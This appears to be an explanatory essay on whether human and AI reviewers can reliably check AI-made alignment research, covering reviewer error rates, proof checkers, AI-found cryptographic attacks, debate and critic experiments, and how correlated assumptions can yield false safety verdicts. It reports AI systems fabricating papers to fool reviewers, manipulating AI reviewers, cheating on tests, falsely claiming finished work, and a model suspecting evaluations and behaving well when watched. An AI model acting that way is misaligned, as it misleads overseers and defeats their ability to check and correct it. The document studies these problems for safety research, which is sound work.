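A reviewer can judge most proposals correctly and still accept more wrong ones than right ones. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 proposals are right, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The reviewer accepts 45 right proposals and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted proposals are right. Now suppose training has made the wrong proposals so convincing that the reviewer accepts half of them. The reviewer then accepts 475 wrong proposals along with the 45 right ones, so only about 9% of the accepted proposals are right. The table shows the results for other reviewers when 5% of the proposals are right.

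| Right proposals the reviewer accepts | Wrong proposals the reviewer accepts | Share of accepted proposals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 68% |

Accepting a tenth as many wrong proposals helps far more than learning to recognise every right one, which barely helps. The reviewer in the last row rejects four out of five right proposals and still ends up with a much better set of accepted proposals than the first reviewer.

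That strictness is a bigger drawback than Leike's remark suggests, because more computing power can produce more proposals but can't give people more time to review them. The strict reviewer accepts only about one proposal in 68. If each takes a week to review properly, finding one to accept takes more than a year on average. About a third of the accepted proposals are still wrong.

Generating more proposals is also dangerous when all of them are wrong. If a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of accepting each wrong proposal, the chance of accepting at least one out of 20 is 88%. A company that keeps asking its AI for proposals until one passes review would then eventually accept a wrong one.

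The result depends heavily on what share of proposals are right before anyone reviews them. If half are right, 90% of those the first reviewer in the table accepts will be right. If one in 10^30 is right, as in the counting argument, no realistic reviewer can help. So Christiano and Wentworth could agree on how good today's reviewers are and still disagree about the plan, because they differ over what an AI would send to the reviewers and how training would change it.

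*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper on training coding agents, gives some support for expecting training to make matters worse. It argues that verifying the agents' solutions has become harder than producing them, because any check is only a stand-in for what the user intended, and further training widens the gap between the two. Code is easier to check than most alignment research, since someone can at least run it.

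One commenter in 2022 suggested avoiding this pressure, which arises when developers train the AI on people's verdicts, by training the AI to imitate existing alignment research instead. Such an AI would be no more likely to fool reviewers than the existing research is, and it could still speed the work up considerably. The idea fits current practice poorly, because companies now train their leading models extensively by reinforcement learning. Imitation would also tend to limit the AI to the kinds of research people already produce.

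### Checking with help from AI

In Leike's weak version, people with AI help are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at producing them. He was generally optimistic that this would be enough to supervise alignment research beyond human ability. In a later talk, he gave the example of a language model that writes an entire codebase. People are bad at finding all the subtle bugs in so much code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it.

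A reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research observed that a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing some key idea, but can't check that nothing is missing when the AI says the paper looks fine. The reader had already seen language models sometimes praise confused reasoning without mentioning the confusion. Leike's example shows that AI help can lower the number of wrong proposals a reviewer accepts, but not how low the number gets.

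Several critics could do better than one. If two reviewers each accept 90% of right proposals and 10% of wrong ones, make independent errors, and must both approve a proposal, 81% of the accepted proposals are right, compared with 32% for one reviewer. If they always make the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. AI critics that learned from the same data, and from graders with the same beliefs, are likely to fall somewhere in between. Another participant in the 2022 discussion suggested debate, in which an opposing AI explains to the reviewer how a proposal is misleading. The commenter was unsure how soon Goodhart's law would undermine such methods too, but thought AI might help enough with alignment before then.

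Leike's weak version still compares two abilities. People with AI help could be much better at judging proposals than at writing them and still accept a fatally flawed one. To defend the companies' plan, he would need to show that the help makes false acceptances rare enough, and the weak version includes no threshold for that.

### What cryptography can show

Another commenter argued that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and that the histories of philosophy and cryptography are full of examples. Leike had worried, mistakenly in the commenter's view, about the opposite problem, that people would struggle to convince others of a good proposal. The commenter added that even if everyone learned to distrust their first impressions and kept looking for counterarguments, they would need to know when it was safe to stop and run the system.

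Christiano replied that people can recognise a good cryptosystem, a method of encrypting messages, much more easily than they can design one. They can also recognise attacks, and arguments that a formal definition of security is inadequate, more easily than they can come up with them. He granted that people often make mistakes. But he thought that many of the famous failures had involved fairly obvious gaps, and that cheap AI labour would have encouraged people to look for something better.

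The commenter gave the example of AES, the encryption standard that protects much of the internet's traffic. Cryptographers designed it only after decades of learning how ciphers can be broken, including by differential cryptanalysis, which looks for weaknesses in how small changes to a message affect its encrypted form. The commenter guessed that designing AES took perhaps 10% of the effort that went into learning to recognise a good cryptosystem. Nobody had proved AES secure, so people still didn't fully know how to recognise a good cryptosystem. If they ever learned, designing a secure one might be trivial by comparison.

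Christiano's comparison is about the effort of judging one more design when the field already knows what to look for, while the commenter's also includes the effort of acquiring that knowledge. The commenter's comparison seems more relevant to alignment, since the field is young and has no settled list of ways a proposal can fail. AI could also help build this knowledge by searching for failures on a scale that people can't manage.

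Cryptography also shows that an attack can be easy to confirm even when nobody can confirm that a design is safe. A design may pass every known test and then fail a new one. HAWK, a digital-signature scheme, for example, survived two years of expert review before an AI attacked it successfully in 2026. In cryptography, people can at least try the attack on the real system without endangering anyone. The commenter also considered cryptography easier than alignment, without explaining why, and suggested that philosophy might be a better comparison.

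### A single property that nobody can check

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, looking for one belief that would explain most of their differences. His best guess was that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy", not just easier than generating them. Wentworth wrote that if he adopted that belief, delegating alignment research to AI would make total sense.

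Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the household goods with hidden flaws show that checking isn't always easy, but Wentworth had treated this as evidence against a different claim, that checking is easier than doing. The goods would count against that claim, he said, only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing what was wrong with the old one. Another commenter said that Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy. In hiring, for example, Christiano thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job.

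Shah also gave an argument for delegation that doesn't depend on how easy checking is. It assumes that AI progress is gradual and people can't stop it, so at some point they have AI systems twice as smart as they are and must align systems four times as smart. If they have failed to align the first systems, further research by people alone probably won't change much. If they have aligned them, they are surely better off using those systems for the research.

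This is a reasonable argument against refusing the AI's help, but it leaves out the case Wentworth worries about most, in which AI systems without harmful goals still produce slop. Relying on slop could be worse than knowing that no solution has been found, especially if that knowledge would persuade people to slow down, which Shah had assumed they couldn't do.

A third critic accused Wentworth of defending the claim that some properties are hard to verify while relying on the stronger claim that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that he didn't need the stronger claim, because even one property that is both necessary for people's survival and hard to verify is enough to prevent people from outsourcing a system's alignment. The properties he suggested included whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it will build another AI, and whether its concept of a "human" would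 apply to new situations the way people's concept does. He added that people can generally outsource the properties that are easy to verify, so the hard ones become the bottleneck.

The critic replied that strategic deception covers many kinds of behaviour, and that developers can check for some of them. They can study simple forms of deception to learn about complicated ones. They can also change or stop using a training process that often produces deceptive systems, and they don't need to catch every such system to notice the tendency. A reader summing up the two positions guessed that the critic saw a more than 30% chance that selecting against detectable kinds of deception would be enough, and that Wentworth saw a less than 5% chance.

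By this stage Wentworth could accept that checking is easier than doing for nearly every piece of alignment research and still reject the plan. If the company has to get the hardest task right, evidence that reviewers do well on typical papers is less reassuring than it first appears.

The difficulty of checking also depends on how much of a project the reviewer is judging. A programmer in the same discussion described getting lost when a colleague took over the next step of a half-finished program, but found a complete feature much quicker to review than to write. Deciding whether it had been the right feature to build was harder because that required knowing the whole plan, though a few months of watching people use it would usually show whether it was.

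### Where experiment or proof can help

Carlsmith's 2025 essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, explains these differences largely by whether experiments or formal methods can help check the work. He separates empirical from conceptual research in the same way. The tasks he calls "number-go-up", where success means raising some clear measure, are the easiest to evaluate. Normal science, including most empirical alignment research, is harder, but he thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating it. Conceptual alignment research resembles philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where the record is worse.

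Work that takes deep thought isn't necessarily conceptual in his sense. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because other people could check it mathematically and test its predictions.

One reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too, giving an example from biology. After a nerve cell releases a chemical messenger, cells reabsorb it. Some sources say this takes about 1 millisecond and others say about 10. The reader believed that the shorter figure measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, and that the scientists had mistaken this for reabsorption. Repeating the measurement would give the same answer, so finding the error requires asking whether the experiment measures what the scientists think it does. The reader expected some empirical alignment research to have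 the same fault.

At least one case fits the prediction that AI-made alignment research would be hard to check. Most of the neuron explanations that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 scored poorly on an automatic test, and even the few that scored well often turned out to be wrong.

Carlsmith agreed that noticing such an error takes conceptual thinking, but said that if an AI suggested the shorter figure measured something else, scientists could plausibly find an experiment to test it. The reader answered that this works only for the errors the AI brings up, and that people can confirm each insight without knowing how many others the AI has missed. Another participant proposed a lower standard, that the AI should be not much worse than human researchers at raising important considerations. That standard can at least be measured, though it wouldn't be enough if human researchers are missing something essential.

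Evidence also lets people with good judgement convince the rest of their field. A different reader pointed out that in science these people often see the answer early, then gather increasingly direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as geologists did with continental drift. In philosophy they can't do this, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. If conceptual alignment research is like philosophy in this way, adding reviewers won't necessarily make the field's verdict more reliable, because nobody can easily show which reviewers are good.

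Carlsmith took some comfort in the commercial incentive to solve evaluation problems, which also slow the automation of other valuable work. This argument applies best to empirical alignment research, because it resembles the science that companies want to automate anyway. It applies less well to problems whose consequences arrive late. One reader noted that when a coding agent cheats by deleting the tests it was supposed to pass, the code doesn't work and the customer notices. Checking the agent's work before use matters more for something like a bridge, which may fail years later and kill people, and the reader put alignment in the same category.

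Another reader took this further, arguing that a company can ultimately judge its progress on capabilities by revenue, and can try again after a failed attempt. For alignment, the reader argued, it has only human judgement, which may be faulty, and it might not get a second attempt. The reader concluded that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people worked on automating both. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible, and that restraint in building more capable AI would be important even if people succeeded in automating alignment research.

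## How well errors in AI-made research are caught in practice

The easiest research to check is a mathematical proof written for a computer. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes out a statement and its proof in full, and a program checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If any step fails, the program rejects the proof, no matter how convincing it sounds or who wrote it.

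Several of the AI results of autumn 2026 came with Lean proofs. In September, OpenAI's AI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians had confidence in the proof because it passed a Lean check. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof extending his 2016 theorem was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, although he still needed time to digest it. The checking program could contain a bug, so people sometimes run more than one. In November, Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used Claude to find a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that it had passed formal checks that included two independent verifiers. Further tests and the judgement of other mathematicians were still to come.

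### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof supports the formal statement, but someone still has to read that statement and decide whether it matches what its author meant. For example, a formal definition of running time might accidentally leave out the time spent looking things up in a table. An algorithm that looks up every answer in an enormous table would then count as fast, and the checker would accept a proof that it is.

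This mattered in October, when OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the exponent for OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like n × log log n ÷ √(log n). For large enough n, this is smaller than cn, however small c is.

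OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its printed paper, so Lean had not checked the exact theorem OpenAI announced. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement within a day and found that it correctly expressed the intended result.

Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a threshold that OpenAI's paper leaves out. The algorithm is therefore no faster than brute force in practice on any computer that could exist. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it matters to anyone hoping to use the algorithm, and proof checkers don't test for such limits.

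At Anthropic, AI models wrote the Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version, according to passages from the company's paper quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The website that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it as mainly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts". Copies of one model are likely to misread an ambiguous definition in the same way, so an outside reader would help most by comparing the Lean proof with the printed version.

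People soon reached the result in other ways. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs intended to be simple. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Three complexity theorists, including the two who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to verify and study OpenAI's proof. Fortnow hadn't verified it himself, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false.

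For work like this, the prediction that checking is about as hard as doing has failed. A person reads a short statement, and a machine checks the rest. The difficulty used to be in writing the formal version. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow described a step so obvious that he left it out when he first wrote up the proof. The step, that a computer can combine some strings of bits in a reasonable time, is very complicated to formalise. But before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of the result he had used as an example of one that lacked a Lean proof, and he suggested that readers might ignore the whole post.

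Wentworth expected checkable breakthroughs outside alignment, and these have now happened in theoretical computer science as well as mathematics. But nobody can yet write a formal statement that a superintelligence is safe, let alone prove it.

### An attack that runs and an attack that doesn't

Both sides used cryptography as an analogy in 2022, and it has since provided direct evidence. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview found, each for about $100,000 in model use.

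One attack was on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, working with a researcher who had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

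The attack uses a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack the scheme, but they hadn't determined whether HAWK had one that could be found. They therefore knew about this type of weakness but missed it in HAWK. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme.

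AI found a flaw in HAWK that human reviewers had missed, but this doesn't show how often AI would do so, because Anthropic described the strongest attacks it had found. If Mythos finds nothing wrong with another scheme, the scheme may be secure, or Mythos may have missed a flaw too. In the HAWK project, one AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, and a second agent then made it work.

Mythos also attacked a weakened version of the cipher LEA. An attack that can be run is easy to confirm, and Anthropic could test this one by choosing a random key and checking whether the attack recovered it.

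The second of the two main attacks, on a version of the AES encryption standard with 7 of its 10 rounds, can't be tested this way because an attacker would need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which nobody could collect. Mythos made the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster, but that didn't remove this requirement. Mythos found the attack in about a week, almost entirely by itself. People had to check the argument itself, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

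This supports the prediction about checking. The researchers spent several hundred hours on the work, including the time to learn the necessary cryptography and prepare the paper. At 300 hours and $200 an hour, the total would be $60,000, not far below the cost of the discovery. Specialists would presumably have been quicker. Other Anthropic researchers had found it much faster to check their agents' weak-to-strong training methods than to invent them, but those methods came with a test score.

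Leike's view that checking is easier than doing could still be right if people do both. Cryptographers had been improving this type of attack for years, so finding the new one without AI would probably have taken them far longer than a month. But the companies plan for AI to do the research and people to check it, so human checking time should be compared with AI research time. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had spent the vast majority of the past few months verifying Claude's results, and they expected human validation to become a bottleneck in cryptography.

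The AES attack is also modest evidence against the prediction about quality, because it turned out to be sound even though no program could score it as a whole. But Mythos could test parts of its idea by computation, and it isn't clear how many other plausible ideas failed when people examined them.

### Papers written to persuade AI reviewers

Most research can't be checked by verifying a formal statement or running an attack, so reviewers read the paper and decide whether they believe it. Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems review papers this way.

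*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference for papers by AI authors. The organisers used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewers, after adjusting the models' instructions so that their scores matched human scores on older papers as closely as possible. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers considered both sets of reviews when choosing which papers to accept.

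The average correlation between the AI reviewers' scores was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This moderate agreement could come from the papers' quality or from a shared bias toward certain surface features. The experts reviewed only papers that the AIs had scored highly, so the conference couldn't measure how many good papers the AIs had rejected. An automated check also found two papers containing attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers.

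In a harder test, *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that had never taken place. GPT-5 could claim spectacular gains, choose flattering comparisons, add impressive statistics, polish the presentation or hide a gap in a proof. It had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them. The reviewers were three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. The researchers set the acceptance threshold using 200 real submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

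The AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the fabricated papers, depending on the technique. They often noticed a problem with a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance, so part of the failure was in scoring rather than detection. A conference could refuse to accept any paper with an unresolved integrity concern.

That rule would waste people's time if AI reviewers raised too many false alarms. o3, which had the best detection result, caught 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 44.9% of the genuine ones. If 50 out of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 would flag about 41 of them along with about 427 genuine papers, so more than nine out of ten flagged papers would be genuine. People would have to investigate nearly half of all submissions and would still miss about nine of the fabricated ones.

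Averaging scores from several reviewers reduces random variation but can't remove a bias they all share, such as being impressed by tidy tables. In a simulation, going from one reviewer to three cut the random variation in the average score to about a third.

The 82% figure comes from deliberate fraud and older models, so it isn't an estimate of how much ordinary AI research would mislead a current reviewer. But even without intending to deceive, an AI could learn to choose flattering comparisons or polish weak work because graders reward it. Newer models may review papers better, though in Epoch AI's November tests they still preferred their own output to better human work.

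*Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) found that AI-written reviews of genuine papers summarised the positive content reliably, but were much weaker at deep criticism and at telling good papers from bad. Their criticisms often sounded plausible but lacked enough support. A busy editor might find such a review helpful because it describes the paper accurately, even if it misses the reason to reject it.

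The reviewers in *BadScientist* saw only the paper and couldn't run anything. In the study of AI-run projects described earlier, reviewers who also looked at the underlying materials could identify several kinds of failure. A fabricated experiment has no real code or logs behind it, so asking for code and logs would probably help more than adding a fourth reviewer.

### Critics and debates

AI can also help a judge instead of replacing one. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in AI-written code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports in its review of past work that CriticGPT and earlier AI critics helped people find flaws in AI-written code and summaries, but sometimes invented problems.

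Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge a stronger one. The stronger model answered 976 competitive-programming problems or 120 abstract visual puzzles, all with known answers, and the weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In one condition, only the stronger model argued for its answer. In the other, a critic also decided whether it agreed with the answer, then argued for its own view as well.

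In three of the five pairs of models, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points with the critic's help, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed about the same. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

Suppose half of the answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of those. If the critic's help means the judge accepts 20% of the wrong answers instead of 30%, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 75% to 82%. A gain of this size is useful for training, where many small improvements add up, but a company couldn't rely on it for a decision it has to get right the first time.

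The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two critic-judge pairs where the critic made no difference, the judge checked far less once the critic was added, and took the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. A human reviewer with an AI assistant could easily do the same. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique.

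An AI that argues for its own work without a critic can make a judge less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight (methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided), describes an experiment in which a single AI adviser argued for one answer, whether it was right or wrong. The stronger the adviser was, the more the judges agreed with it and the less accurate they became. Someone who reads a well-written AI research report with no critic is in much the same position as those judges.

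*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared a single adviser with debate, using 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each question, a judge chose between a true and a false statement, then read the arguments and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

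| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |

Debate clearly helped people, but they were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A vote that gave more weight to confident judges did better. The roughly 28% of individual judgements that people were most confident in were correct 75% of the time. A company could act only on those judgements, but it would then have no usable verdict on most of its questions.

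AI judges had mixed results. Debate helped GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after both methods, though its drop after debate could have been due to chance. The score of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. This is a reason for companies that use groups of AI reviewers to mix models and have them vote separately.

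Wentworth expects the worst trouble from training against the judges, which these debaters hadn't done. Carro and colleagues cite two training experiments from 2026 with mixed results. Wells and colleagues found that debate training improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback.

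A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which Elasky and colleagues summarise, compared oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Experiments on today's models could therefore make these methods look more reliable than they would be on stronger systems, where people most need them.

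### What is known about alignment research itself

None of these experiments was designed to measure how well reviewers catch errors in alignment research. The alignment evidence described so far consists of individual cases, such as the errors in GPT-4's explanations of neurons. These cases show that people catch some errors, but not what share, because errors that everyone missed are not counted.

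Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch requires work with known faults. Researchers could plant errors in sound alignment papers, such as a bug in the code or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results, and record how many the reviewers found, how often they objected to sound work and how long they took. But people can plant only errors they understand, which may be easier to find than the ones that matter most. Reviewers could also read old papers whose faults came to light later. AI reviewers might have read about those faults in training, so this would work better with human reviewers who didn't know the papers.

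Another approach is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts judge a difficult task with AI help, and researchers compare their verdicts with those of experts. The non-experts stand in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Sandwiching could show whether AI help lets a newcomer judge as well as an alignment researcher on questions where alignment researchers are usually right. It can't show this for questions on which the experts disagree or share a mistake.

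The results of Elasky and colleagues also suggest an audit that a company could run with little effort before anyone relies on an AI critic. The audit would use tasks with known answers to test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors, and whether the judge actually checks the critic's objections. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that the same conditions would matter on work that no program can check.

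Most methods of scalable oversight also assume that people can split a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a part that may still be hard, which is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model can show about whether the next AI agent is scheming. Splitting the work helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research. Researchers could ask one group of experts to judge the whole and another to judge the parts, and see which group's members agree more with each other. But agreement would be only weak evidence, because experts with the same blind spot would also agree.

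## How sound papers can add up to a false verdict of safety

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if reviewers caught every error in every alignment paper, a company could still draw the wrong conclusion about whether its next AI system was safe. Their argument is about AI agents that are not scheming. They set aside two other ways the companies' plan could go wrong: a scheming agent might sabotage the research, or people and agents together might fail to find a way to align the next system. In the second case the company would at least know it had no solution, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about a company that mistakenly believes it has one.

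The research must lead to an overall safety assessment, because someone has to decide whether to deploy the next system. The assessment could be a long formal argument or one person's judgement after reading the evidence. Either way, its risk estimates should be calibrated, meaning that if a company gave each of 100 systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one would be scheming. The estimated risk must also be low. If the new system will also do alignment research, the assessment has to include an estimate of whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the system after it.

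### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can safely find out whether a very capable AI is aligned by trying it out, so researchers study proxies, such as honesty tests, deliberately misaligned models, and probes for signs of deception in a model's internal computations. Someone then has to decide how much each result reveals about the AI that a company wants to deploy.

This is one of the hard-to-supervise tasks on which Bowkis and colleagues expect people's judgement to be systematically flawed. Other such tasks include combining many results into one estimate and steering the research, which involves deciding what is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole covers enough ground.

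At first, people would do most of these tasks while agents ran the experiments. Later, the agents would invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and would write more and more of the assessment. People would then be like a funding body reading the results of its grants. The agents would take over the hardest judgements at about the time the systems being assessed became most dangerous.

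Scientists have often been wrong about questions of this kind. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, though they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Physics recovers from such mistakes because researchers build on a wrong idea and eventually find that it doesn't work. Recovery is less reliable in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, a company might deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake, and then it could be too late to recover.

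Anthropic has already had to correct a safety verdict after the fact, though in a much milder case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in its models as "low". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company had previously rated the risk "very low" and now thinks that rating was already too favourable in February. The change was small, no catastrophe followed, and Anthropic deserves credit for revising the rating in public. But by then it had spent months acting on the more optimistic one.

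### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more of the errors in AI-made research than in human research, partly because training on human approval favours mistakes that people don't notice. Their other reasons would apply even if the human graders had no consistent bias.

Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name. This is easy to fix once someone notices it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent could give a test away through wording that looks ordinary to a person.

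An agent might also base its argument on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns it learned from more data than anyone could read. People who can't follow the argument can't find errors in it, however much time they have.

Agents also make review harder because they can write far more papers than people can, which means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to hurry. Copies of one model are likely to repeat each other's mistakes because they share the same weights (the numbers set during training), whereas human researchers would make somewhat different mistakes.

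Errors could spread further once agents choose their own measures of success. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents tried to raise a score called PGR, which people had invented. If an agent invents the next such score and the score has a hidden flaw, all the research aimed at raising it will have the same flaw.

The evidence for this argument is weaker than the reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These figures show that models often misbehave when they can't succeed, but not that people have more trouble spotting AI errors than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. To test their claim, researchers would need to give reviewers human and AI papers of similar difficulty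 that contain known errors.

### Ten favourable papers

Combining evidence from several papers can lead to a false verdict of safety even if nobody made an error in any of them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could mislead in the same direction.

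As an invented example, suppose that before reading ten papers, a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new system is scheming. Each paper reports one experiment, which has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. All ten results are favourable.

The odds of scheming start at 3 to 7. A favourable result is half as likely from a scheming system as from a safe one, so each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them divide the odds by 2^10, or 1,024:

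(3 ÷ 7) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.0004

The chance of scheming is then about 0.04%, or one in 2,400.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten papers is false. If it is, each experiment has a 0.8 probability of a favourable result whether or not the system is scheming, so the experiments can't tell the difference. The probability of ten favourable results is now:

- if the system is safe: 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107
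- if the system is scheming: (0.8 × 0.4^10) + (0.2 × 0.8^10) ≈ 0.0216

Ten favourable results are now only about five times as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. The odds that the system is scheming are (3 ÷ 7) × (0.0216 ÷ 0.107), or about 0.086, which is a probability of about 8%. That is roughly 190 times the figure the company got by treating the papers as independent.

The ten results can't rule out that the assumption is false, because they are just what the company would see if it were. They even raise the probability that it is false from 20% to 26%. If it is false, the company has learned nothing from the papers, and the chance of scheming is still 30%. The chance that the assumption is false and there is scheming is therefore 26% of 30%, or about 8%.

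| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if a shared assumption may be false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 0.00004% | 7.9% |

After about ten papers, more of the same kind make almost no difference. This weakens the case for a plan whose main advantage is that AI can produce a lot of research. The company would do better if five of the ten papers relied on a different assumption that also had a 20% chance of being false, independently of the first. The same ten favourable results would then bring the chance of scheming down to about 2%. Testing the original assumption until its chance of being false fell to 5% would have about the same effect.

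The answer depends heavily on the 20% figure, which nobody has a good way to estimate. With a 1% chance that the assumption is false, the risk after ten papers would be about 0.5%, still 11 times the independent figure. The company may also not know which assumptions its papers share. Some are easy to see, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others may come from the training of the agents that did the research, or from beliefs that all the human reviewers hold. An assumption can also stop being true. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would lose its support at once.

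### An assumption that many safety tests share

Behavioural tests of alignment share one such assumption, that a model acts in a test much as it would anywhere else. That assumption has become harder to rely on. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

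To see how much this could weaken the evidence, return to the ten papers without the shared assumption. Suppose a scheming model suspects a test 96% of the time, and whenever it does, it behaves as well as a safe model would. The probability of a favourable result from a scheming model then rises from 0.4 to 0.784:

(0.96 × 0.8) + (0.04 × 0.4) = 0.784

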